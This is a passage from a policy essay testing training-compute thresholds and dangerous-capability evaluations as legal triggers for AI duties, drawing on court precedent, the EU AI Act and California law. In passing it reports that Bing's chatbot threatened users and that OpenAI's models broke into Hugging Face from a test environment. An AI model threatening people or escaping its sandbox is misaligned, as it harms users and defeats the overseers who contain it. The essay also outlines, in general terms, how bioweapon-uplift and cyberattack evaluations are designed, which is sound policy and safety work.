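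The sixth step requires estimates of over-inclusion and under-inclusion among models just above and just below the cut-off. A cut-off fails if the only evidence for it compares models far from it. The study of transit officers' running times had the same weakness. A cut-off also fails if moving it would clearly reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Usually, moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the choice depends on how much harm each does.

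### Where the analogies break down

The FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint to permit a company to sell a drug, whereas a legislature adopts an AI risk indicator to impose obligations on developers. Mistakenly adopting an indicator can therefore burden developers unnecessarily, rather than allow a product that should have been kept off the market.

| | Officials accept a poor measure | Officials reject a good measure |
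|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Patients take a drug that does not help them | Patients wait for a drug that works |
| AI duty | Developers of harmless models carry the duty | Developers of dangerous models escape it |

Copying the FDA's standard for a validated surrogate into AI law would protect developers more than the public. When the FDA is cautious about a surrogate, it keeps an unproven product away from patients, but a legislature that was equally cautious about an AI indicator would leave an unproven product on the market without imposing any duty on its developer.

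The comparison with drugs applies directly again when an AI law uses a measure to release a developer from a restriction. If a company may sell a model once it passes a capability evaluation, the evaluation substitutes for evidence that the model is safe, and the FDA's strictness makes sense. The same evaluation could therefore be good enough to trigger further testing but not to clear a model for sale. A compute threshold does a little of both, since it imposes duties for models above it and can give false reassurance about models below it.

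Insurers also have far more data. The motor insurer in the earlier example had 120,000 car-years of records, while outside estimates in October 2025 put only a few models above California's threshold. Those models are not independent observations either, because a handful of companies build them with similar methods. If the results for any two models have a correlation of r, then n models tell a statistician about as much about the average as

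n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

The data also go out of date quickly. A driver's age probably indicates about the same crash risk this year as last year, but AI developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, findings about models trained with 10^26 FLOP would two years later apply to models trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Evidence for an AI indicator should therefore have an expiry date, which neither the actuarial standard nor the hiring guidelines would usually require.

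### Whether evidence should come before rules

Because the data are so weak, some researchers want legislators to wait. A few days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They saw "no solid evidence" behind the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order. They wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible discoveries to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does.

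Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is skewed, so a policy of waiting for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure. A system can also have a clean record until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful launches. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent years calling for more research as a way to delay regulation. They also object that the 2024 statement did not disclose five of its authors' ties to companies. This is a fair complaint, but it does not show that the statement's argument is wrong.

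Casper and colleagues' main contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. If a compute threshold forces the wrong company to register, they consider the extra paperwork a practically negligible burden. They agree that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well.

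The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues also called for more transparency in 2024 and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which counts historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. It also recommends policies that generate evidence for later decisions. Both camps could probably accept a duty to notify, and both would want strong evidence for a ban.

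They offer less guidance on the duties in between. Casper and colleagues include independent risk assessments among their fifteen process measures and argue that such measures are generally far less burdensome than substantive rules. That may be true for the largest companies, but a full outside assessment could cost a small developer more than a narrow restriction on one use of its model, so calling a duty "process" doesn't reliably indicate how burdensome it is. The 2024 statement never specifies what a high standard would be, and a catastrophe without precedent leaves no record of losses until it happens. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of such risks is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. If they are right, a law that insisted on an estimate would rule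 out every trigger for these risks, even one that only required developers to file a form.

### More evidence for heavier duties

A better approach is to require stronger evidence for indicators that trigger heavier duties. Under the hiring guidelines, a test that unfairly excludes more people already needs a stronger link to the job, and the FDA grants different kinds of approval for different grades of surrogate endpoint.

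Workplace safety law offers another model. In a 1980 case about benzene, which can cause leukaemia, three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court discussed how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could act on imperfect data. If it set the exposure limit at 5 parts per million, it could still require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less, to find out whether the limit was too high. A similar idea came up later for cottonseed mills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower limits on dust exposure, but the medical experts unanimously recommended health surveillance, partly to collect the missing evidence.

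The table applies this idea to the six steps. Like the procedure itself, the grades are a proposal.

| | Notify | Publish and test | Licence or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and duty | A named risk | A named risk, and what the tests should reveal about it | A named risk, with an acceptable level stated in advance |
| Measurement | A developer can calculate the value from a written method | An outsider can reproduce the result | Several independent parties agree, even near the cut-off |
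| Association | A plausible mechanism and some supporting data | A measured association among recent models, with its uncertainty | Strong evidence about this model or very similar ones |
| Developers' responses | A list of known ways to avoid the trigger | A hired team cannot avoid it cheaply | Evidence that changing the indicator changes the risk |
| Alternatives | A short written comparison | A comparison that uses data on real models | Evidence that no lighter duty would control the risk |
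| Errors at the cut-off | A rough count of the developers covered | Ranges for both kinds of error | Narrow ranges near the cut-off, and a chance for the developer to contest them |

Legislators who attach several duties to one indicator need enough evidence to justify the heaviest one. They should also consider the combined burden of light duties on the same developer, because a dozen reports can cost as much as an audit. An indicator that fails the test in one column may still pass the test for the lighter duties in the column to its left, so legislators should often respond to a failed test by keeping the trigger and lightening the duty.

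Under the strictest column, a regulator who must collect strong evidence before halting a model may act too late to prevent irreversible harm. OSHA's statute addresses this problem by allowing an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers face "grave danger", and OSHA must then issue a permanent standard within six months. An AI law could similarly allow a short halt on weaker evidence, with a fixed end date. Courts can still block emergency measures, as an appeals court did with OSHA's 1977 emergency benzene standard before it took effect.

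### What American courts already require

American legislatures don't have to follow this procedure. When a company challenges an economic regulation in a statute, courts normally uphold it if the legislature could have had any rational basis for it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that this basis may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". California, New York and Illinois all put their compute and revenue thresholds in statutes, so a developer that argued only that 10^26 was the wrong compute threshold would almost certainly lose. It might do better arguing that a duty to publish safety documents compels speech, because the First Amendment can require the government to provide real support for a rule. In 2001, an appeals court sent back federal limits on the size of cable companies partly for lack of such support.

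A federal agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also needs some evidence that the problem it is regulating exists. In *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit struck down rules for cable television partly because the commission had no such evidence. Courts give agencies more leeway on predictions. In 1978, reviewing the commission's decision to break up only the 16 most "egregious" combinations of media owners, the Supreme Court ruled that a judgment about the future did not need complete factual support.

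In the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an exposure limit that rested on a presumption of danger. OSHA had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, although the studies linking benzene to leukaemia mostly concerned much higher exposures, such as 150 to 650 parts per million among Turkish shoemakers. OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit. Four justices held that it first had to find a significant risk at existing levels. A fifth voted against the rule on the separate ground that Congress had delegated too much power.

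Three of the four added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but they denied that this requirement was a "mathematical straitjacket". They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and could err on the side of overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

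The decision interpreted OSHA's statute, so it does not bind an AI regulator whose statute is worded differently. But a regulator that presumed every large model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise would invite the same challenge, unless its statute allowed the presumption, as the EU's AI Act does. Critics think the Court asked for too much evidence. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) argued that demands for numbers leave agencies either to do nothing or to claim more certainty than they have. The significant-risk test can also lead to long disputes. When the D.C. Circuit (2017) reviewed OSHA's limit on silica dust, industry groups argued that the agency lacked evidence of a significant risk, while unions argued that the rule was too weak.

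Courts have also reviewed how agencies choose a cut-off. The D.C. Circuit (1994) considered limits on metals in sewage sludge that farmers and gardeners use as fertilizer. For chromium and selenium, the EPA had set one limit at the 99th percentile of concentrations in a survey of treatment plants. The statute required limits tied to expected harm, and the court held that a percentile does not measure harm. The EPA argued that the limit added a margin of safety, but the court wanted a risk analysis to support the margin too. According to the EPA, the court sent the limits back for modification or additional justification.

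The EPA had also asked for more leeway because the limits were optional and meeting them only exempted sludge from further controls. The court reviewed this exemption as strictly as the rest of the scheme. A rule that covered the ten most capable AI models would be open to the same objection if its statute required a risk-based limit. The 1994 court relied partly on *Chevron* deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, but that probably doesn't matter here because the EPA had accepted that its statute required a link to risk.

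The closest precedent for a compute threshold may be the D.C. Circuit's *MCI WrldCom Inc v. FCC* (2001). The FCC wanted to relax price controls on local telephone companies wherever they faced competition. Measuring competition directly was slow and costly, so the FCC decided to count how many of a company's switching offices contained competitors' equipment. For one service, a company generally needed such equipment in 15 percent of its offices in a metropolitan area to get limited pricing freedom, and in 50 percent to get fuller freedom. Long-distance companies, which paid these prices, objected that the count was a poor measure of competition and that the percentages were arbitrary.

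The court upheld the triggers, saying that an agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air" but that the number only has to fall within a "zone of reasonableness". The FCC had done modest versions of several of the six steps. Outsiders could easily verify the count. One check found that where competitors had equipment in about 18 percent of offices, they also had more than 2,000 miles of fibre-optic cable. The FCC had compared other measures and found them worse. It also had an answer to manipulation, because competitors who install costly equipment cannot easily recover the investment, and the equipment can still serve customers if its owner fails.

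This satisfied a court, but in August 2012 the FCC suspended the triggers after finding significant evidence that they were not working as it had predicted and did not accurately reflect competition.

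## Testing training compute as a trigger

The first step of the procedure is to name the risk and the duty, but training compute has no direct link to any particular harm. A developer uses the same kind of arithmetic to teach a model French, chemistry or network intrusion. At best, compute indicates how capable a model is in general. It therefore suits the AI Act, which compares models with the most advanced ones, better than it suits California's law, which targets specific kinds of catastrophe.

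Even in Europe the fit is imperfect, because the 10^25 threshold stays fixed while the standard for "most advanced" rises. A model that exceeded the threshold in 2024 still exceeds it today, however far it has fallen behind. Compute is also a poor indicator of the risk from specialized models. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this with a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

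### Estimating the number

Developers usually estimate compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change afterwards takes about 4 more. This gives

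training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

the figure for the company in the opening example. The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used a fifth of them at a time would need the same compute.

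A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer has to estimate what share of full speed its chips achieved. For a training run of 480,000 chip-weeks, a share of 40 percent would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a share of 35 percent would give 3.2 × 10^25.

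The method of counting training compute matters most for models close to the threshold, and legal disputes will mostly concern those models. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 let a provider use any method that it judges accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. A provider whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 0.95 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and still be within the margin. Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for most models, but not for those close to the threshold.

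### What counts as training

Deciding which operations to include is harder than counting them. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They argued that research linking compute to performance covered only that stage, and that later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and at most about 14 percent in large models. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and other companies do so after release, so a regulator that counted fine-tuning would have to keep recalculating the total. However, Heim and Koessler acknowledged that later improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

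Legislators chose a broader count of training compute. A recital to the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text that another model writes). California's statute includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data.

The broader count now looks right, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published an article in 2025 with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The article reported that the compute companies used to train models to reason had grown roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a developer that used a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining would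 be using equal amounts within about half a year.

| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | Left out, according to Epoch AI | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model for this one to imitate | Usually left out, according to Epoch AI | Not mentioned |
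| Changes by another company | That company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Wording leaves it unclear whether the original company's compute counts |

The one-third rule comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines. It keeps a small business that adapts a large model from taking on the original developer's duties.

The formula above also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempted answers and learns from only some of them. In the opening example, the company spends another 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP at this stage. Suppose its model writes 50 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 10.4 trillion of them. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about 6:

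writing: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 4.0 × 10^25

learning: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.04 × 10^13) = 2.5 × 10^25.

If officials count both, the model's total is 1.01 × 10^26 and California's duties apply. If they count only the operations that change the model's parameters, the total is 6.1 × 10^25 and the duties don't apply. The statute counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably covers both, but a developer could argue that only the operations that change the parameters count.

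*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that developers by default count all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, and exclude items only under stated criteria. This still leaves room for dispute over whether to count attempts that the model generated and the developer discarded. Heim also co-wrote this study, and its broad default differs from the pretraining-only count of 2024. The study notes that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier, so a counting rule in a statute could go out of date just as fast.

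### Who can check the total

The developer has the best records of how much compute it used for training, and outsiders mostly rely on what it discloses. Heim and Koessler argue that others could verify the amount without learning trade secrets, because the cloud companies that rent out chips know how much their customers use. This would not help with a developer that owns its data centres.

Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking a declared compute total and finding a training run that nobody declared. To check a declared total, an auditor could compare the estimate based on parameters with the one based on hardware, since a false figure would have to match both to escape detection. Finding an undeclared run would depend on whistleblowers and on monitoring large clusters of chips.

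Outsiders without such access can badly misjudge training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that public estimates of the compute used to train its Claude models had typically been too high. This also casts doubt on outside counts of how many models exceed a threshold, such as the 2025 estimate that only a few exceeded California's. Compute therefore passes the second step for a regulator that has the power to inspect records, as the EU's AI Office now does, but not for the general public.

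### From compute to danger

The evidence that compute tracks anything important begins with scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources used in training and a model's performance. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, or how badly they predicted text. When developers divided compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, loss L fell with compute C roughly as

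L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. The pattern was so regular that developers could predict a large model's loss from those of much smaller models.

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on the finding that more compute lowers loss. They argue that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures affect more of society.

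The evidence gets weaker at each stage of this argument. Experiments establish the link between compute and loss. The link between loss and a specific ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, is looser and harder to predict. The link from ability to catastrophe is mostly reasoning, for the lack of data described earlier. Suppose the three correlations were 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5, and each quantity affected only the next one. Compute and harm would then have a correlation of

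0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38,

and compute would account for about 14 percent of the variation in harm. The figures are invented, but they show how an almost perfect scaling law can coexist with a weak indicator of risk.

The scaling experiments also compared models that differed enormously in compute but used similar methods, whereas officials have to compare models within a narrow range of compute whose developers use different methods. Two Meta models provide an example from around the EU threshold. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In December, it released Llama 3.3 70B, which it said performed about as well. The second model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining. The AI Act presumes that the first model has high-impact capabilities but not the second,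 unless Meta's training after pretraining added more than half as much compute again.

This pair shows why the third step of the procedure adjusts for release date, though hardly anyone outside the companies has the data to make that adjustment. Compute may still be useful, since Meta might have built an even better model if it had used its newer methods with more compute.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. They argue that a first filter has to work early and cheaply, and compute can be known before any capability test results or user counts. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a threshold mostly spares small companies. They would use the threshold to decide which developers must notify a regulator and investigate their models. The results of those investigations would determine what safeguards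 the developers need. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that a regulator could lift them if they proved unnecessary.

Sara Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds fixed in law were unlikely to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she raised relevant problems but paid too little attention to the purpose of a threshold, which can be a useful filter without measuring risk accurately. They were right about that, but a filter still has to catch the risky models. They also suggested that the relationship might shift gradually, but events since then have favoured Hooker's view that it is changing fast.

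### More ability from less counted compute

The fourth step is to check whether developers can lower the indicator without lowering the risk. Heim and Koessler consider compute relatively hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model if the design and training method stay the same. But developers choose their designs and methods, and Epoch AI's article describes three ways in which those choices weaken the link between compute and ability.

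Some training operations improve a model much more than others. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o additional training in reasoning. o1-high also spent longer on each question. It scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50 percent. Epoch AI guessed that the additional training had used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and judged that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. If the pretraining had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the additional training would have raised the total to no more than 2.2 × 10^25, and the two models would look nearly identical to an official who saw only that total.

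Some of the compute behind a model's abilities is used to train or run other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly this way. Synthetic data has a similar effect. Epoch AI estimated that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 with a stronger model took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Companies also train separate reward models to grade answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers attributed their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to such models.

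The third problem is that a model can do more after training if its user lets it think for longer or gives it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. Anthropic made Claude much more useful for programming by building Claude Code around it, which added nothing to its training compute. A threshold on training compute cannot distinguish a model that answers in one second from the same model working for a week with a thousand copies of itself.

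Distillation can reduce a developer's duties in California. A company that trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells only a student model trained with 10^25 is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company does not owe a transparency report when it releases the student. A company that distills its student from another developer's teacher may never become a frontier developer.

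Companies have a good commercial reason to distil models even if they don't intend to avoid the law, because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Engineers hired to evade a compute threshold would therefore probably succeed at little extra cost. A threshold still covers some developers because they want the best possible model and so have a reason to use more compute, not because evasion is hard.

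### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Even if no developer tries to avoid a threshold, better training methods gradually weaken it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers' methods become about six times more efficient each year. If C₀ is the compute needed for some level of ability today, the compute needed after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t.

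An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. The rate of decline is uncertain, and small differences in it compound, as the table shows for the same ability.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
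| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, efficiency gains offset a tenfold reduction in compute in a little over 15 months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could have used about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the best model that 10^26 FLOP could produce when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

Estimates of the rate depend on which models analysts compare. If one company wastes compute on an inefficient model, a competitor can soon match it with less, and progress looks faster than it was for the leading companies. But the competitor's lower figure is the relevant one for a legal threshold, because the regulator wants to know how little compute someone needs to reproduce a dangerous ability. The rate may also have changed recently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's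 models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Better methods, more compute or both could produce such a change.

Greater efficiency is not enough reason for a legislature to lower its threshold automatically each year. Heim and Koessler point out that it also lets smaller companies train models that reach a fixed threshold, so the duties fall on companies less able to afford them. If models just above the threshold prove harmless, that is a reason to raise it. A given ability can also become more dangerous as attackers learn to use it, or less dangerous as hospitals, banks and software companies learn to defend themselves.

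Erben and colleagues avoid some of these problems by proposing a compute threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than one that tracks a fixed level of ability. They would review the threshold regularly. This suits the AI Act, which compares models with the most advanced ones. It would suit a law about mass casualties less well, because the top 20 models could be dangerous one year and the top 30 the next.

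### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic published some of the missing data on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities.

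According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, his co-author on that paper, Sam McCandlish, then clarified on social media that the figure included reinforcement learning. This answers the objection that the figure might cover only pretraining and so be lower than the total the state laws use.

The disclosure is the best evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 is under-inclusive. If a model that advances the frontier can fall below it, the laws of California, New York and Illinois exclude some of the most advanced models from their definitions of "frontier model". Anthropic may still have a large developer's duties, because "most" suggests that at least one of its models exceeded the threshold. It may also publish safety information voluntarily. But the state laws do not require a transparency report for the release of a model below 10^26, and they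 would not cover a company that had trained only such models, even if those models were the most capable in the world.

Kaplan gave no totals for individual models. In reply to backslashN, another forum user guessed that several of the Opus models were below the threshold and that Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, were above it. If that guess is right, the threshold still separates Anthropic's strongest models from the rest. If Fable was also below it, the threshold misses one of the two strongest public models. The disclosure doesn't show which is true, or whether the totals include synthetic data or the compute behind any teacher models. It also covers only one company, which may be unusually efficient.

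The same lack of detail makes it hard to tell whether compute is a poor indicator or the threshold is just too high. If Anthropic's best model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and its weaker ones used 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, compute would still rank the models correctly, and a lower threshold would solve the problem. But if its best model used less compute than a weaker one it released a few months earlier, no threshold could cover the best model without also covering the weaker one. Regulators could find out by asking each large developer for the compute total, counting method and release date of every model. This would take developers little work, since they already keep these records.

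backslashN sees the news as bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Those agreements assume that dangerous models will need so much compute that inspectors can find where they are being trained. The worry is reasonable, but Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need far more chips for the experiments that lead to an efficient method than for the final training run. If so, a developer's total computing capacity would be informative even if the compute used for any one model was not.

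### Alternatives and errors near the cut-off

One alternative at the fifth step is therefore a law that covers any developer that spends more than a set amount on computing or AI research each year, whatever it spends on a single model. Distillation would not help a developer avoid the law, because spending on the teacher model, the student model and experiments would all count. Epoch AI suggests regulating organizations partly because this avoids arguments about which operations belong to which model. However, the law could cover a company with a large budget that builds only harmless models, and miss an outsider that copies an efficient method and spends less than the threshold.

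Another alternative is effective compute, which adjusts the raw figure for efficiency. If a developer's methods are 36 times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Someone has to estimate how efficient each developer's methods are, and the developer has a reason to keep those methods secret and understate their efficiency. Heim and Koessler would instead combine raw compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones.

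A legislature could also drop the threshold for the lightest duties. In November 2026, Newsom's office released recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A universal rule misses no company, but it is also the most over-inclusive option, so its burden has to be small enough for a two-person start-up.

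Almost nobody has the data needed for the sixth step. Estimating the errors at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP requires a list of models trained with between, say, 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and some test of which are dangerous. Outsiders have neither the compute totals nor comparable test results. The two Llama models show that models with the same level of ability can fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold, and the Anthropic disclosure shows that the American threshold misses some leading models, but neither example gives an error rate. Until somebody collects those figures, the argument over lowering the American threshold to 10^25 will rest mainly on judgments about whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to cover a safe one.

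### Verdicts by weight of duty

The table applies the pass marks proposed in the procedure to training compute used alone.

| | Notify | Publish and test | Licence or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and duty | Passes, if the law treats compute as a sign of general capability | Doubtful, because compute does not indicate which dangers to test for | Fails |
| Measurement | Passes, with a written counting rule | Passes only if auditors can inspect the developer's records | Fails near the cut-off |
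| Association | Passes | Unproven among recent models | Fails |
| Developers' responses | Passes, because the main ways around it are known | Fails, because distillation is cheap and common | Fails |
| Alternatives | Passes, since a developer can calculate it before training | Unproven, because developers keep the data private | Fails, because capability tests are more direct |
| Errors at the cut-off | Barely passes, since outside counts have been unreliable | Fails for lack of data | Fails |

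Training compute is a good enough indicator to require a developer to notify a regulator and provide basic facts about its models, but it does not by itself justify a licence requirement or a halt. Heim and Koessler would go further, since they think a compute threshold can also justify requiring evaluations. That is defensible for models above the threshold, because their developers can usually afford to test them. But the threshold can miss dangerous models below it, and attaching a lighter duty, the usual remedy for an indicator that fails, does nothing about those. To reach them, a legislature needs a lower threshold or a second indicator.

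## Testing dangerous-capability evaluations as a trigger

A capability evaluation tests directly for a dangerous ability, much as the Supreme Court in *Dothard* suggested testing prison guards' strength. Such a test could catch a dangerous model that was trained efficiently enough to fall below a compute threshold.

### From a threat to a score

Testers start with a threat model, which sets out who might cause a harm, what steps they would have to take and what usually stops them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum on how its members test their models, describes three common ways to turn a threat model into a test.

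| Approach | What testers do | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative assessment | Compare the model's scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe | The new model scores consistently lower |
| Bottleneck assessment | Test for a skill that experts think attackers lack | The model cannot supply the skill |
| Threat simulation | Act out a large part of the attack in a safe imitation | The model barely improves the chance of success |

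Suppose biologists think most novices would fail to make a pathogen because they cannot do the laboratory work. A tester could recruit 32 novices, give them a harmless procedure that needs the same skills, and let a randomly chosen half use the model. The rest would have only ordinary sources such as textbooks and search engines. If eight of the 16 people with the model succeed and four of the 16 without it do, the success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the 25-percentage-point difference runs from about −7 to 57 points, so the model may have given no help or a great deal. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 15 to 35 points. A developer that wanted to avoid a legal duty could run the small study and truthfully report no statistically significant effect.

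Anthropic used estimates for part of this comparison when it tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could help develop novel biological weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card, the technical report published with it. Participants had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help. Sixteen worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and sixteen on rare earths.

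Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Most participants (13 in one scenario and 14 in the other) thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold.

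Opinions about what would have happened without the model are weaker evidence than results from a control group. The measures also gave conflicting results, with the estimated time saved rising sharply while feasibility stayed low. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents in detail, agreed with Anthropic's decision but asked what number would have crossed the threshold. Legislators who relied on such a test would have to set that number in advance and choose which measure counts.

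Testers can often let a model attempt a cyberattack by itself. They might build an imitation company network in which a complete attack takes 20 steps, and count how many the model completes. They would then compare the result with those of earlier models, or with the time a human expert needs. Suppose a model averages nine steps when it can generate 10 million tokens per attempt, and 14 with 100 million. A law with a cut-off of ten steps would cover the model only if testers allowed the larger number of tokens. The tests also carry risk, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

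### How a score becomes a duty

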